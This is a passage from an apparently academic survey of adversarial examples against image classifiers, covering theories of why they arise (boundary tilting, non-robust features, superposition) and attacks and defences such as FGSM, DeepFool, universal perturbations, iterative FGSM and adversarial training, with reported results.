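Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, rejected the argument that small changes to each pixel have a large effect because images have many pixels. The change $\epsilon m n$ grows with the number of pixels, but so does the score $w \cdot x$ if the pixels and weights keep the same distribution, so the ratio between them stays constant. To test this, they enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear support vector machine on each version. Fooling the classifier on 99% of test digits took a perturbation with an L2 norm of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large size. Both amount to a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel.

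The objection is valid but limited. Whether the attack succeeds depends on how $\epsilon m n$ compares with the score the attacker has to overcome, and the number of pixels alone does not determine that. But the enlarged images contained only interpolated pixels and some noise, so the test provides little evidence about photographs whose extra pixels add detail.

Their second argument uses a linear classifier that has no adversarial examples. Every image has random noise in its left half, while its right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. The trained classifier gives no weight to the left half and equal weight to each pixel in the right half. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the decision boundary, and a person would also find that image ambiguous. Linearity is therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples, since the weights must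 also point in a direction that people do not associate with the difference between the classes.

Tanay and Griffin proposed that this happens through tilting. Real images vary a great deal in some directions of pixel space and hardly at all in others. A boundary can tilt along a direction in which the data barely vary without changing its answers on the data, yet end up very close to every image. Adding a third pixel to the toy classifier shows how:

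$$g(x) = 3x_1 - 4x_2 - 100x_3$$

If $x_3$ is zero in every natural image, this classifier gives the same answers on them as before. But raising $x_3$ by 0.017 lowers the score from 1.6 to −0.1 and changes the label. FGSM previously required a perturbation of 0.229 to change it.

A large weight on a pixel that never varies does not help a classifier fit its training images. But a classifier can overfit by putting a large weight on a pixel that varies slightly and happens to help separate a few difficult training images. Tanay and Griffin trained support vector machines on the 3s and 7s at seven strengths of regularisation, which discourages large weights. They measured the angle between each classifier's weights and the line joining the average 3 to the average 7. The angle rose from 5% of a right angle under the strongest regularisation to 92% under the weakest. The perturbations also changed,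 from a visible blend of a 3 and a 7 to faint noise of the kind that fools deep networks.

The experiments are all on linear classifiers, so the claim that deep networks suffer from the same overfitting is a hypothesis. Adversarial examples also transfer between models, and independently trained networks often make the same mistake on the same example. Overfitting doesn't easily explain this, because overfitted models should make different mistakes.

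### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that networks share these mistakes because they have learned something true about the data. In their terms, a feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With labels $y$ of −1 or +1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

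A useful feature is robust if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has done the worst that the budget allows:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\inf_{\|r\| \le \epsilon} y \cdot f(x + r)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature helps predict the correct label, but a small adversarial change to the image can make it misleading. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so a network uses both robust and non-robust features. An attack changes the non-robust features, which people cannot see.

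The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (2019) perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image slightly until a standard network assigned it a randomly chosen wrong class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the new dataset shows dogs labelled as ships and frogs labelled as trucks. A new network trained only on this data classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder version, all images of a given class were perturbed towards the same wrong class and given that label, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. Test accuracy was still 43.7%. The perturbations must have carried information about the classes, because nothing else in the images could have taught the network the right answers.

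Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and got 62.0% and 33.4%. The finding looks solid, but it is narrower than the title of the 2019 paper suggests. Ilyas and colleagues note that other causes may exist, and cite adversarial examples that another researcher designed not to transfer. Networks trained on those examples did not learn to classify ordinary images.

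Crawford and colleagues measured how common each kind of adversarial example is. They attacked a ResNet-50 and tested the resulting images on four more ResNet-50s, trained in the same way from different random starting weights. If the other networks' outputs hardly changed, the example exploited a flaw in one network, which they call an adversarial bug. At an L-infinity budget of 3/255, 39.6% of the successful examples changed the other networks' outputs by less than a tenth of the normal difference between two classes. At 8/255, only 0.2% did. So both accounts can be right, with flaws in individual networks mattering at the smallest budgets and shared features at larger ones.

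In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned whether non-robust features should be called features. They trained networks by methods that do not use labels, such as filling in hidden patches of an image, and then tested how useful the learned representations were for classification. They compared the results with training on natural images and took the worst score over four training methods. On CIFAR-10, images containing only robust features scored 0.791, while those containing only non-robust features scored 0.307. Non-robust features seem to be shortcuts for predicting labels, with little value for other tasks.

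The features account also predicted that training on a dataset stripped of non-robust features would produce a robust network without adversarial training. When Crawford and colleagues tested this, it held only at small perturbation budgets. Their network had 42.2% robust accuracy at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network had 61.6%.

### Explanations from 2025 and 2026

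Several recent papers look for the cause of adversarial vulnerability inside the network. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap and activating one partly activates others. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built small artificial networks with controllable overlap. The attack directions closely matched those predicted from the overlap, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 or more. When the layer was wide enough to give every class its own direction, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. The rate at which attacks transferred between networks rose from 5% to 98% as correlations in the data forced the networks into the same arrangement of features.

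Stevinson and colleagues present this as a refinement of the linear explanation, in which linearity lets the gradient find an attack and the overlap determines which directions are sensitive. They claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. Their main tests on images used vision transformers rather than convolutional networks, and the predicted pattern weakened sharply as they widened the layer before the output. The evidence for convolutional networks is more indirect. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found signs of less superposition in adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18, but they had no way to reduce superposition directly in a real network and test whether it became more robust.

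In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) start from the set of inputs that a network assigns to a given class with more than 90% probability. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions of pixel space, while the natural images of a class vary in about 10 to 20. Most of the set looks like noise to a person. Goodfellow and colleagues had seen the same thing in 2014, when a maxout network gave some digit more than 50% probability on 98.35% of images of pure noise.

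If each class takes up so much of the space, every image should lie close to every class. Across 18 networks, those whose class regions had fewer dimensions did have higher robust accuracy. This is a correlation, and the paper's geometric model does not fully account for imperceptible adversarial changes. The model treats the class region as a full-dimensional ellipsoid and places a random point at an L2 distance of about 7 from it (a squared distance of about 50), while a perturbation within the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 has an L2 length of at most 1.7.

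The strongest recent support for the linear explanation is a theorem. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, consider convolutional networks with random weights and two classes. They prove that, with probability at least 0.95, a single gradient step changes the label at an L2 distance of order $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input values. This is essentially the smallest distance possible. The proof has three parts:

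- The output at $x$ is probably no larger than some constant $a$.
- The gradient there probably has a length of at least $C$.
- Within a distance of $2a/C$, the gradient changes by at most $C/3$.

Following the gradient for a distance of $2a/C$ therefore lowers the output by at least $\frac{2a}{C} \cdot \frac{2C}{3} = \frac{4a}{3}$, which is more than enough to change its sign. The third part is the local linearity that the 2014 paper assumed. A random network has learned nothing, so neither overfitting nor non-robust features can explain its adversarial examples. However, the theorem does not cover trained networks, and its conditions allow smooth versions of the ReLU but not the ReLU itself.

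Linearity explains well how tiny changes to many pixels add up, but it explains much less well why trained networks are sensitive in some directions and not others, or why different networks share those directions. The other explanations mostly address these gaps, so several of them may be true together.

### Training on one-step examples

Because FGSM is cheap, Goodfellow and colleagues could compute new adversarial examples at every step of training. Their training loss averages the loss on the original image and the loss on its FGSM version:

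$$\tfrac{1}{2} J(x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2} J\big(x + \epsilon\, \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y)),\, y\big)$$

On MNIST with $\epsilon = 0.25$, adversarial training reduced a maxout network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. It also reduced a larger network's error rate on ordinary digits from 1.14% to an average of 0.78%. Training on two kinds of random noise of the same size gave almost no protection, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% on FGSM examples. When the adversarially trained network made a mistake, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

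The 17.9% error rate measures resistance only to FGSM, the attack used in training. Because FGSM uses the gradient only at the original image, a network can learn to resist it in two ways. It can classify every image within the perturbation budget correctly, or it can change its loss so that a step along the gradient at the original image does not cause an error. An attack that takes several steps and recomputes the gradient at each one would distinguish these cases, but the paper does not report one.

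Later work found two problems with one-step training. Kurakin and colleagues described the first, label leaking, in another 2016 paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. Networks trained on FGSM examples became more accurate on those examples than on unaltered images, although an attack should make images harder to classify. FGSM computes its perturbation from the correct label, so the perturbation contains a clue to it. In the two-pixel classifier, every image of class A receives the pattern $(-\epsilon, +\epsilon)$ and every image of class B the pattern $(+\epsilon, -\epsilon)$. A network that learns to recognise these patterns can classify the image from the pattern alone. The remedy is to compute the perturbation from a label other than the true one, such as the network's own prediction. Goodfellow and colleagues' network shows no sign of label leaking, since its error on FGSM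 examples stayed far above its error on ordinary digits.

The second failure, catastrophic overfitting, is more sudden. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM examples at a perturbation size of 8/255 and tested it with a ten-step attack. Robust accuracy fell from 45% to 0.5% within an epoch (one pass through the training data), while the network still resisted FGSM.

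Checkpoints saved every 100 batches show the collapse in more detail. Between two of them, accuracy on ordinary images rose from 73% to 80% while accuracy under the ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM direction and the ten-step direction dropped from 0.82 to zero, so the one-step gradient no longer pointed towards the adversarial examples. Because of this gradient masking, robust accuracy also appeared to rise under a weak iterative attack, reaching 86% with three small steps.

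Pan also suggests why training does not recover. The training loss varied by no more than 7.5% along a straight line from a running average of the network's weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. Robust accuracy fell by about three quarters along the same line, so the loss gave almost no signal for moving back toward the robust weights. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) gives a different explanation, in which the network comes to treat the perturbation as a trigger, like the pattern that activates a backdoor in a model. If so, catastrophic overfitting would be closely related to label leaking.

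One common remedy is to start the FGSM step from a random point near the image. *SORA* (2026) credits a 2020 paper by Wong and colleagues with showing that this can prevent the collapse. However, in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a control experiment that combined random starts with an extra penalty in the loss still collapsed in one of three runs.

Multi-step adversarial training is more dependable but takes several times as much computation. Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images drops. The reset alone does not fix plain FGSM training, because the average eventually drifts too. Combined with a modified loss that keeps the average robust, the reset prevented collapse in every run. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, this combination reached 27.15% robust accuracy under a strong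 suite of attacks. That was slightly above the multi-step method used for comparison, with roughly half the computation.

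## 2015: DeepFool and the shortest distance to a different label

Neither FGSM nor L-BFGS is a good way to measure a network's robustness, because FGSM usually changes an image more than necessary and L-BFGS is slow. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed DeepFool to find, in a few gradient steps, perturbations at least as short as those from either method.

DeepFool estimates the distance from an image to the decision boundary, which is the set of images where two classes tie for the highest score. The smallest L2 perturbation that changes the label is the straight line to the nearest point on this boundary. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), from earlier the same year, had defined a classifier's robustness as the average of this distance. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also divided each distance by the length of the image:

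$$\hat\rho = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \frac{\|r(x)\|_2}{\|x\|_2}$$

Here $D$ is the test set. A value of 0.01 means that the perturbation is on average 1% as long as the image.

### Projecting onto the boundary

The boundary of a linear classifier with two classes, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, is flat, and the shortest route to it runs at a right angle, along $w$. Moving the image by $t\,w$ changes the score by $t\,\|w\|_2^2$. To bring the score to zero, the attacker therefore needs

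$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w$$

which has length $|f(x)| / \|w\|_2$.

For the toy classifier $g(x) = 3x_1 - 4x_2$ at (0.8, 0.2), the score is 1.6 and $\|w\|_2 = 5$. The formula gives a perturbation of (−0.192, 0.256), with a length of 0.32. No shorter L2 perturbation reaches the boundary, but the second pixel changes by 0.256, more than the 0.229 that is enough if both pixels change equally. The nearest point on the boundary therefore depends on the norm. DeepFool's L-infinity version uses

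$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_1}\, \text{sign}(w)$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. This gives (−0.229, 0.229), which is the FGSM step with exactly the right budget. For other norms, the attacker changes the formula in the same way.

The boundary of a deep network is curved, so DeepFool replaces $f$ with its linear approximation at the current image, projects the image onto the flat boundary of that approximation, and repeats from the new image until the label changes. With two classes, this is Newton's method for finding a zero of $f$, which in one dimension moves from $x$ to $x - f(x)/f'(x)$. With many pixels, the linear approximation has many zeros, and each step goes to the nearest one.

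A curved toy classifier shows how this works. Let $h(x) = x_2 - x_1^2$, with label A if $h$ is positive and B otherwise. The image (0.8, 0.2) has the label B, and DeepFool moves it as follows:

| Step | Image | $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.800, 0.200) | −0.4400 |
| 1 | (0.602, 0.324) | −0.0391 |
| 2 | (0.583, 0.340) | −0.0004 |

Each step moves the image closer to the boundary but not across it, so the label stays B. To push the image across, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02. The total length after two steps is 0.258, or 0.263 with this overshoot, compared with a true distance of 0.256.

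DeepFool does less well from (0.2, 0.6), which has the label A. The first step is 0.520 long and crosses the boundary, but the nearest boundary point is only 0.459 away. About half of the excess comes from going too far, since a step of 0.489 in the same direction would reach the boundary. The rest comes from the direction, which DeepFool took from the gradient at the original image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

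With more than two classes, there is a boundary between the current label $y$ and every other class $k$. Writing $z_k$ for the logits, DeepFool estimates the distance to each boundary as

$$d_k = \frac{|z_k(x) - z_y(x)|}{\|\nabla z_k(x) - \nabla z_y(x)\|_2}$$

and projects onto the nearest one. This need not be the boundary with the second most likely class. Suppose that the current label leads one class by 1 and another by 3, and that these gaps close at rates of 2 and 10 per unit of distance. The boundaries are then 0.5 and 0.3 away, so DeepFool moves towards the class with the lower score. The calculation needs a gradient for every class, which is expensive with ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

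### The first measurements on ImageNet

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the three attacks on six networks. LeNet is a small early convolutional network, NIN (Network in Network) is somewhat larger, and CaffeNet is a close variant of AlexNet. The figures are average perturbation lengths relative to the image, with the time per image in brackets.

| Network | DeepFool | FGSM | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
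| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 (110 ms) | 1.0 (20 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 (50 ms) | 0.39 (10 ms) | 0.12 (over 2 s) |
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.12 (180 ms) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 (220 ms) | 0.13 (50 ms) | 0.039 (over 7 s) |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 (510 ms) | 0.035 (50 ms) | – |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (800 ms) | 0.047 (80 ms) | – |

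DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations. Its perturbations were slightly shorter than those from L-BFGS, and it was at least 30 times as fast, with the ImageNet networks timed on a graphics card and the others on a laptop. On GoogLeNet, a perturbation about 1/500 the length of the image vector was enough to change the label.

The gap between DeepFool and FGSM comes partly from how the researchers compared them. FGSM uses a fixed perturbation size, and they chose the smallest one that made the network misclassify 90% of the images. Easier images therefore received larger perturbations than they needed, while DeepFool stopped as soon as each image's label changed. The table also uses the L2 norm, although FGSM is designed for L-infinity. On the four smaller networks, FGSM's perturbations were about four to five times as large as DeepFool's in L2, but only about two to three times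 as large in L-infinity.

### How a weak attack can mislead

The researchers then trained the four smaller networks for five more epochs on adversarial examples alone. Training on DeepFool examples increased the average distance to the boundary by about 50% for the MNIST networks and 40% for NIN, while training on FGSM examples sometimes reduced it. On unaltered images, NIN's test error fell from 11.5% to 11.2% after training on DeepFool examples but rose to 21.2% after training on FGSM examples.

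Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that the FGSM perturbations were too large. A large enough change can make a handwritten 1 look like a 7 even to a person, and training the network to call that image a 1 is harmful. To test this, they doubled and tripled the DeepFool perturbations before training, and the resulting networks were less robust. This supports their explanation, but it doesn't show that all training on FGSM examples is harmful. Goodfellow and colleagues had mixed in unaltered images and recomputed the perturbations as the network learned, whereas this experiment used the same examples for all five epochs.

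In another test, the researchers trained NIN on FGSM examples at a lower learning rate and measured its robustness after each epoch with both FGSM and DeepFool. The FGSM measurements overstated the improvement and didn't show a loss of robustness in the first epoch. The DeepFool results also call for caution, since the researchers used DeepFool both to train the networks and to measure the improvement. Part of the gain could be resistance to DeepFool in particular. Testing this would require a stronger attack.

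### One perturbation for most images

DeepFool computes a new perturbation for each image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) uses it to build a single perturbation that changes the labels of most images. The algorithm starts with $v = 0$ and goes through a set of images one at a time. If adding $v$ doesn't change an image's label, the algorithm uses DeepFool to find the smallest extra perturbation that does, adds it to $v$, and shrinks $v$ back within the size limit. It repeats the pass through the set until $v$ changes the labels of enough images.

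The researchers used 10,000 ImageNet training images and tested the result on the 50,000 validation images. With an L-infinity budget of 10 out of 255, the perturbations changed these percentages of labels:

| Computed on | Same network | Five other networks |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.3 | 39.9–74.0 |
| VGG-F | 93.7 | 42.1–71.8 |
| VGG-16 | 78.3 | 55.8–73.1 |
| VGG-19 | 77.8 | 53.6–73.5 |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9 | 39.2–46.2 |
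| ResNet-152 | 84.0 | 45.5–50.5 |

The VGG networks are plain stacks of convolutional layers, and a perturbation built for one of them transfers best to the other networks most like it. The percentages include changed labels on images that the network had already misclassified. A perturbation built from only 500 training images, one for every two classes, changed over 30% of GoogLeNet's labels.

One perturbation can work on many images, apparently because the boundaries near those images face in related directions. If the directions were unrelated, a universal perturbation would have to be about as long as random noise that changes the label. For ImageNet, the researchers estimated this length at about 20,000 in L2, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. Their universal perturbations had a length of 2,000. Random noise of that length changed only 10% of CaffeNet's labels.

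To look for shared directions, they collected the smallest perturbations for many images. Each perturbation is at a right angle to the nearby boundary. They then extracted the 100 directions that best summarised these perturbations. A random combination of these directions, again with an L2 length of 2,000, changed 38% of the labels on new images. The boundaries therefore do share directions, but a random combination of them is much less effective than the algorithm, which changed 85% of the labels with the same L2 length.

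Training VGG-F on universal perturbations made it only slightly more robust to them. After five epochs on a mixture of ordinary and perturbed images, a newly computed perturbation still changed the network's label on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%. After a second round of training, the rate was 80.0%.

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) found the nearest boundary point to an image, then the nearest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and continued for up to 50 directions. On 100 CIFAR-10 images and two kinds of ResNet, the distance to the boundary grew slowly, mostly in the first few directions. The boundary usually stayed close between these directions as well. This is further evidence against the 2013 idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets. The measurements exclude directions in which a pixel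 would leave its valid range before the image reached the boundary. For the ordinary network, these could be up to 60% of the directions sampled.

Paiton and colleagues also measured how sharply the boundary curves. Adversarial training flattened the boundary and moved it further from the inputs. With or without adversarial training, the boundary curved more along the directions found by the attack than along random ones. DeepFool's flat approximation may therefore be least accurate in the directions that matter most for its search.

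### Later attacks that get closer

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, identified two reasons why DeepFool's perturbations are too long. Each step starts from the current image and ignores how far it has moved from the original, and the attack stops at the first wrong label. Their attack, FAB, projects both the current image and the original onto the approximate boundary and moves to a weighted average of the two projections. Once the label changes, FAB goes a tenth of the way back towards the original and continues searching. It also keeps pixels within their valid range during the projection, while DeepFool clips them afterwards.

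Robust accuracy averaged 56.1% under DeepFool and 35.6% under FAB with 100 random starts, across six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models and five L2 budgets. FAB later became one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, a standard test suite.

Like DeepFool, FAB is also unaffected by the scale of the logits. Multiplying all the logits by a million doesn't change any label, but it can make the gradient of the cross-entropy loss so small that the computer rounds it to zero. In the distance formula, the factor multiplies both the gap between the logits and its gradient, so it cancels. On a defended ResNet-110 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, Croce and Hein found that a multi-step attack on the cross-entropy loss left robust accuracy at 90.2%, while FAB reduced it to 0.3%. When they divided the logits by a million, the cross-entropy attack reduced robust accuracy to 2.5% with a suitable step size.

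The smallest perturbation that changes an image's label ends exactly on the decision boundary and meets it at a right angle. In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) tested whether DeepFool's perturbations have these two properties. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, they could shorten many of the perturbations by about a tenth without restoring the original label. The cosine similarity between the perturbation and the gradient at the perturbed image averaged only 0.14, whereas it would be 1 if the perturbation met the boundary at a right angle.

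SuperDeepFool corrects the direction. It runs DeepFool until the label changes, computes the gradient $w$ of the difference between the new and old logits there, and keeps only the part of the perturbation that lies along $w$:

$$r \leftarrow \frac{r \cdot w}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w$$

If the correction restores the original label, the attack repeats both steps. In the curved toy example, one correction shortens the perturbation from 0.520 to 0.499. Trimming it back to the boundary would shorten it further to 0.463, close to the true distance of 0.459.

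The table gives the median L2 length and the average number of gradient computations per image on two ImageNet ResNet-50s. ALMA is a general-purpose optimisation attack that adjusts the weight on misclassification as it runs.

| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Gradients | Adversarially trained | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.31 | 23 | 1.36 | 34 |
| ALMA | 0.10 | 100 | 0.85 | 100 |
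| FAB | 0.10 | 900 | 0.81 | 900 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 | 37 | 0.80 | 49 |

DeepFool had overestimated the typical distance on the ordinary network more than threefold. Carlini and Wagner's attack had already found shorter perturbations than DeepFool, but it needed far more computation. SuperDeepFool does not always find the shortest perturbations. On a robust MNIST model, its median was 1.37, compared with 5.31 for DeepFool and 1.26 for ALMA, which used about 20 times as many gradients as SuperDeepFool.

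DeepFool also did badly when Cinà and colleagues compared 102 attack implementations. They scored each attack from 0 to 100, where 100 means that for every image it matched the smallest perturbation found by any attack. Under L2 on CIFAR-10, two DeepFool implementations scored 40.6 and 32.3, while the best attack scored 92.9. Under L-infinity, FGSM scored 62.9 and DeepFool 46.8, the reverse of the 2015 result. One likely reason is that Cinà and colleagues searched for the smallest FGSM budget for each image separately, whereas the 2015 comparison used one budget for all images. Four of their five CIFAR-10 models also had defences.

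Some researchers still use DeepFool to measure robustness. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) reports the length of DeepFool's perturbations as "worst-case robustness", including for adversarially trained models. Since stronger attacks often find much shorter perturbations, such figures may be several times too high.

In 2026, Scionis and colleagues combined minimum-distortion attacks including ALMA and a new one, APGDmin, but not DeepFool, FAB or SuperDeepFool. APGDmin uses the gradient to guess the distance to a different label, much as DeepFool does, and starts with that guess as its perturbation budget. It reduces the budget after each success and raises it after each failure. With 4,000 forward and backward passes per image, the L2 combination scored between 96.7 and 99.9 on 13 models that the researchers had not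 used to design it. The scale is like that of Cinà and colleagues, except that 100 means matching the best result from this smaller pool of attacks, so the scores don't show how close the perturbations are to the true minimum.

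## 2016 to 2017: Iterative FGSM and projected gradient descent

FGSM uses one gradient, computed at the original image, so it cannot correct its direction along the way. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues replaced its single large step with many small ones and recomputed the gradient after each. Iterative FGSM starts from the original image, $x_0 = x$, and repeats

$$x_{k+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_k + \alpha\, \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_k, y))\big)$$

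Each round has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
2. Move every pixel value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction of its gradient's sign.
3. Pull back any value that is now more than $\epsilon$ away from its original.
4. Pull back any value that is now below 0 or above 255.

With a budget of 16, for example, a pixel value of 250 can end up anywhere between 234 and 255.

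Kurakin and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1, one brightness step, and ran the attack for $\min(\epsilon + 4,\ 1.25\epsilon)$ rounds, which gives 10 rounds at a budget of 8 and 20 at a budget of 16. This heuristic lets a pixel value reach the edge of its budget with a few rounds to spare, without making the experiments too slow.

They also introduced a targeted version, the iterative least-likely-class method. With $y_{LL}$ for the class that the network considers least likely for the original image, it steps down the loss for that class:

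$$x_{k+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_k - \alpha\, \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_k, y_{LL}))\big)$$

The step size and number of rounds are the same as before.

### When small steps help

Iterative FGSM uses only the signs of the loss gradient, so extra steps help only if a sign changes along the way. On the linear toy classifier $g(x) = 3x_1 - 4x_2$, the signs are (−1, +1) everywhere, so ten steps of 0.025 from (0.8, 0.2) end at (0.55, 0.45), the same point as one step of 0.25. Extra steps don't help on the curved classifier $h(x) = x_2 - x_1^2$ either. Its gradient, $(-2x_1, 1)$, changes direction with $x_1$, but neither sign flips for pixels between 0 and 1.

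Here is a classifier where one does:

$$k(x) = x_2 + 4(x_1 - 0.5)^2 - 0.22$$

The label is A if $k$ is positive and B otherwise. The image (0.6, 0.4) has $k = 0.22$, so its label is A. Both gradient entries are positive there, so the attacker lowers both pixels. With a budget of 0.2, FGSM moves to (0.4, 0.2). This takes the first pixel past 0.5, the value that lowers $k$ most, and $k$ is 0.02, so the label is still A. Four steps of 0.05 instead bring the first pixel to 0.5, where it stays because its gradient is zero, while the second pixel keeps falling to 0.2. There $k$ is −0.02, so the label changes to B.

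Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, state that FGSM finds the best possible perturbation if the gradient is constant throughout the budget. They measured how closely a network meets this condition by taking the cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. When a ResNet-18 trained on FGSM examples went through catastrophic overfitting, the similarity fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. Until then, single-step and multi-step attacks had been almost equally effective.

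In large ImageNet networks, the gradient changes direction considerably as the input is perturbed, even without adversarial training. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) compared one-step and multi-step perturbations on a normally trained Inception-v3 and found an average cosine similarity of only 0.13 between them.

### Printed and photographed adversarial examples

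Kurakin and colleagues ran FGSM and the two iterative methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using Inception-v3 and budgets from 2 to 128. FGSM halved the network's accuracy at the smallest budgets. Accuracy then changed little until a budget of about 32, after which it fell slowly to almost zero at 128, where the perturbation makes the image unrecognisable to people. The basic iterative method lowered accuracy more than FGSM at budgets below 48 and then stopped improving. The least-likely-class method made the network misclassify most images even at small budgets.

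All of these attacks feed the altered file straight into the network. But a robot or phone app gets its images from a camera, and an attacker who can only put an object in front of that camera cannot control individual pixel values. To test whether adversarial examples still work after being printed and photographed, the researchers printed original and adversarial images side by side on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone. A program used QR codes in the corners of each page to find, straighten and crop the images before Inception-v3 classified them. The researchers held the phone by hand in normal indoor lighting, without precisely controlling the angle or distance, and did not adapt the perturbations to the camera.

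For each method and budget, they ran the test on 102 randomly chosen images and 102 selected ones. The network had to classify the selected images correctly before the attack and wrongly, with at least 80% confidence, after it. The main measure was the destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial examples that the network classified correctly after they were photographed. The table gives the results in per cent at a budget of 16. The two accuracy columns are for random images.

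| Method | Accuracy on adversarial files | Accuracy on photos of them | Destruction rate, random images | Destruction rate, selected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3 | 36.4 | 12.5 | 5.1 |
| Basic iterative | 28.4 | 49.0 | 40.4 | 60.0 |
| Least-likely class | 1.0 | 60.0 | 72.2 | 87.5 |

Printing the images reversed the order of the methods. The least-likely-class method was by far the strongest on files but the weakest on paper, where accuracy on even the unaltered images was only 71%. FGSM was almost as effective on paper as on files. Smaller perturbations survived printing less well, and at a budget of 2 the three methods had destruction rates of 61%, 72% and 82% on random images. Each test used about a hundred images, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gaps between the methods at a budget of 16 are far larger.

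Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative methods find subtler perturbations, which depend on exact combinations of pixel values. Printing and photographing blurs the image and adds noise, which upsets those combinations. An FGSM perturbation is cruder. It moves nearly every value by the full budget along a direction that works over a wide range of step lengths, so it can lose some of its strength and still work. Two other results fit this explanation:

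- Selecting confident mistakes helped FGSM examples survive but made iterative ones more fragile. An iterative attack apparently reaches high confidence by tuning the perturbation more finely.
- In a separate test on 1,000 images, changes in brightness and contrast destroyed under 5% of the FGSM and basic iterative examples. Blur, noise and JPEG compression, which alter fine detail, destroyed up to 80–90% of iterative examples.

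In a demonstration, the researchers also showed printed adversarial images to a phone app that ran a different network, and the app misclassified a washing machine. The photograph experiment gives a lower bound on what an attacker could do, since an attack designed for the camera should survive being photographed better. Iterative examples also transfer less well to other networks than FGSM examples do, possibly because they fit one network's details too closely.

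### Adversarial training on ImageNet

Earlier work had tried adversarial training only on small images. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied it to Inception-v3 on ImageNet, using 50 machines. They replaced half of the 32 images in each batch with adversarial versions and gave these less weight in the loss. To avoid label leaking, they generated the adversarial images with a single step towards the least likely class. A network trained at one fixed perturbation budget resisted only perturbations of that size, so they drew a new budget between 0 and 16 for each image.

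The table gives the share of validation images that the network classified correctly.

| Attack | Training | Unaltered | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, least likely class | ordinary | 78.4 | 30.8 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
| One step, least likely class | adversarial | 77.6 | 73.5 | 74.0 | 74.5 | 73.9 |
| Iterative, least likely class | ordinary | 78.3 | 23.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
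| Iterative, least likely class | adversarial | 77.4 | 29.1 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
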